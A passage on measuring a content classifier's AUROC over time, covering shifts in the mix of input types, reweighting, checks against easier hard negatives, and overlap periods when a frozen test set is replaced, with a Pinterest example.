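| Ordinary | 97% | 0.998 | 90% | 0.998 |
| Topic-adjacent | 2.5% | 0.97 | 7% | 0.97 |
| Hard negatives | 0.5% | 0.80 | 3% | 0.84 |
| Overall | | 0.9963 | | 0.9913 |

The overall AUROC fell by 0.005, which might look as though an update had damaged the classifier. To check, the evaluator combines July's AUROCs with January's shares:

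$$0.97 \times 0.998 + 0.025 \times 0.97 + 0.005 \times 0.84 = 0.9965.$$

With the mix held constant, the AUROC rose by 0.0002, so the change in the mix caused the whole fall. (Using July's shares for both months gives a rise of 0.0012, because hard negatives count for more. The size of each effect depends on which shares the evaluator holds constant, but here both calculations point the same way.)

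Reweighting can't explain why the AUROC on hard negatives rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The classifier may have improved, or July's hard negatives may have been easier. The evaluator can find out by running January's version of the classifier on July's inputs, which requires keeping the old version. An AUROC of 0.84 would mean the inputs became easier, while 0.80 would mean the update improved the classifier. This result also needs a standard error.

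The frozen set will eventually need replacing, and an overlap period keeps the old results comparable with the new ones. For two or three releases, the evaluator runs every classifier on both the old set and its replacement. If one classifier flags 20% of the old hard negatives and 26% of the new ones, the new set is 6 points harder for that classifier. Another classifier might differ by 1 point, so the evaluator can't subtract 6 from all later results. If privacy rules force a company to delete some of the stored requests, comparisons over time should use only the inputs that remain.

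The labelling and sampling tools need the same kind of overlap. When Pinterest updates the model that produces its risk scores, it runs the estimate with both the old and new scores and checks that the results agree within their uncertainty. If the measured share of violations jumps, the team relabels the same content and has experts check the items that most influence the estimate before accepting the jump as real.
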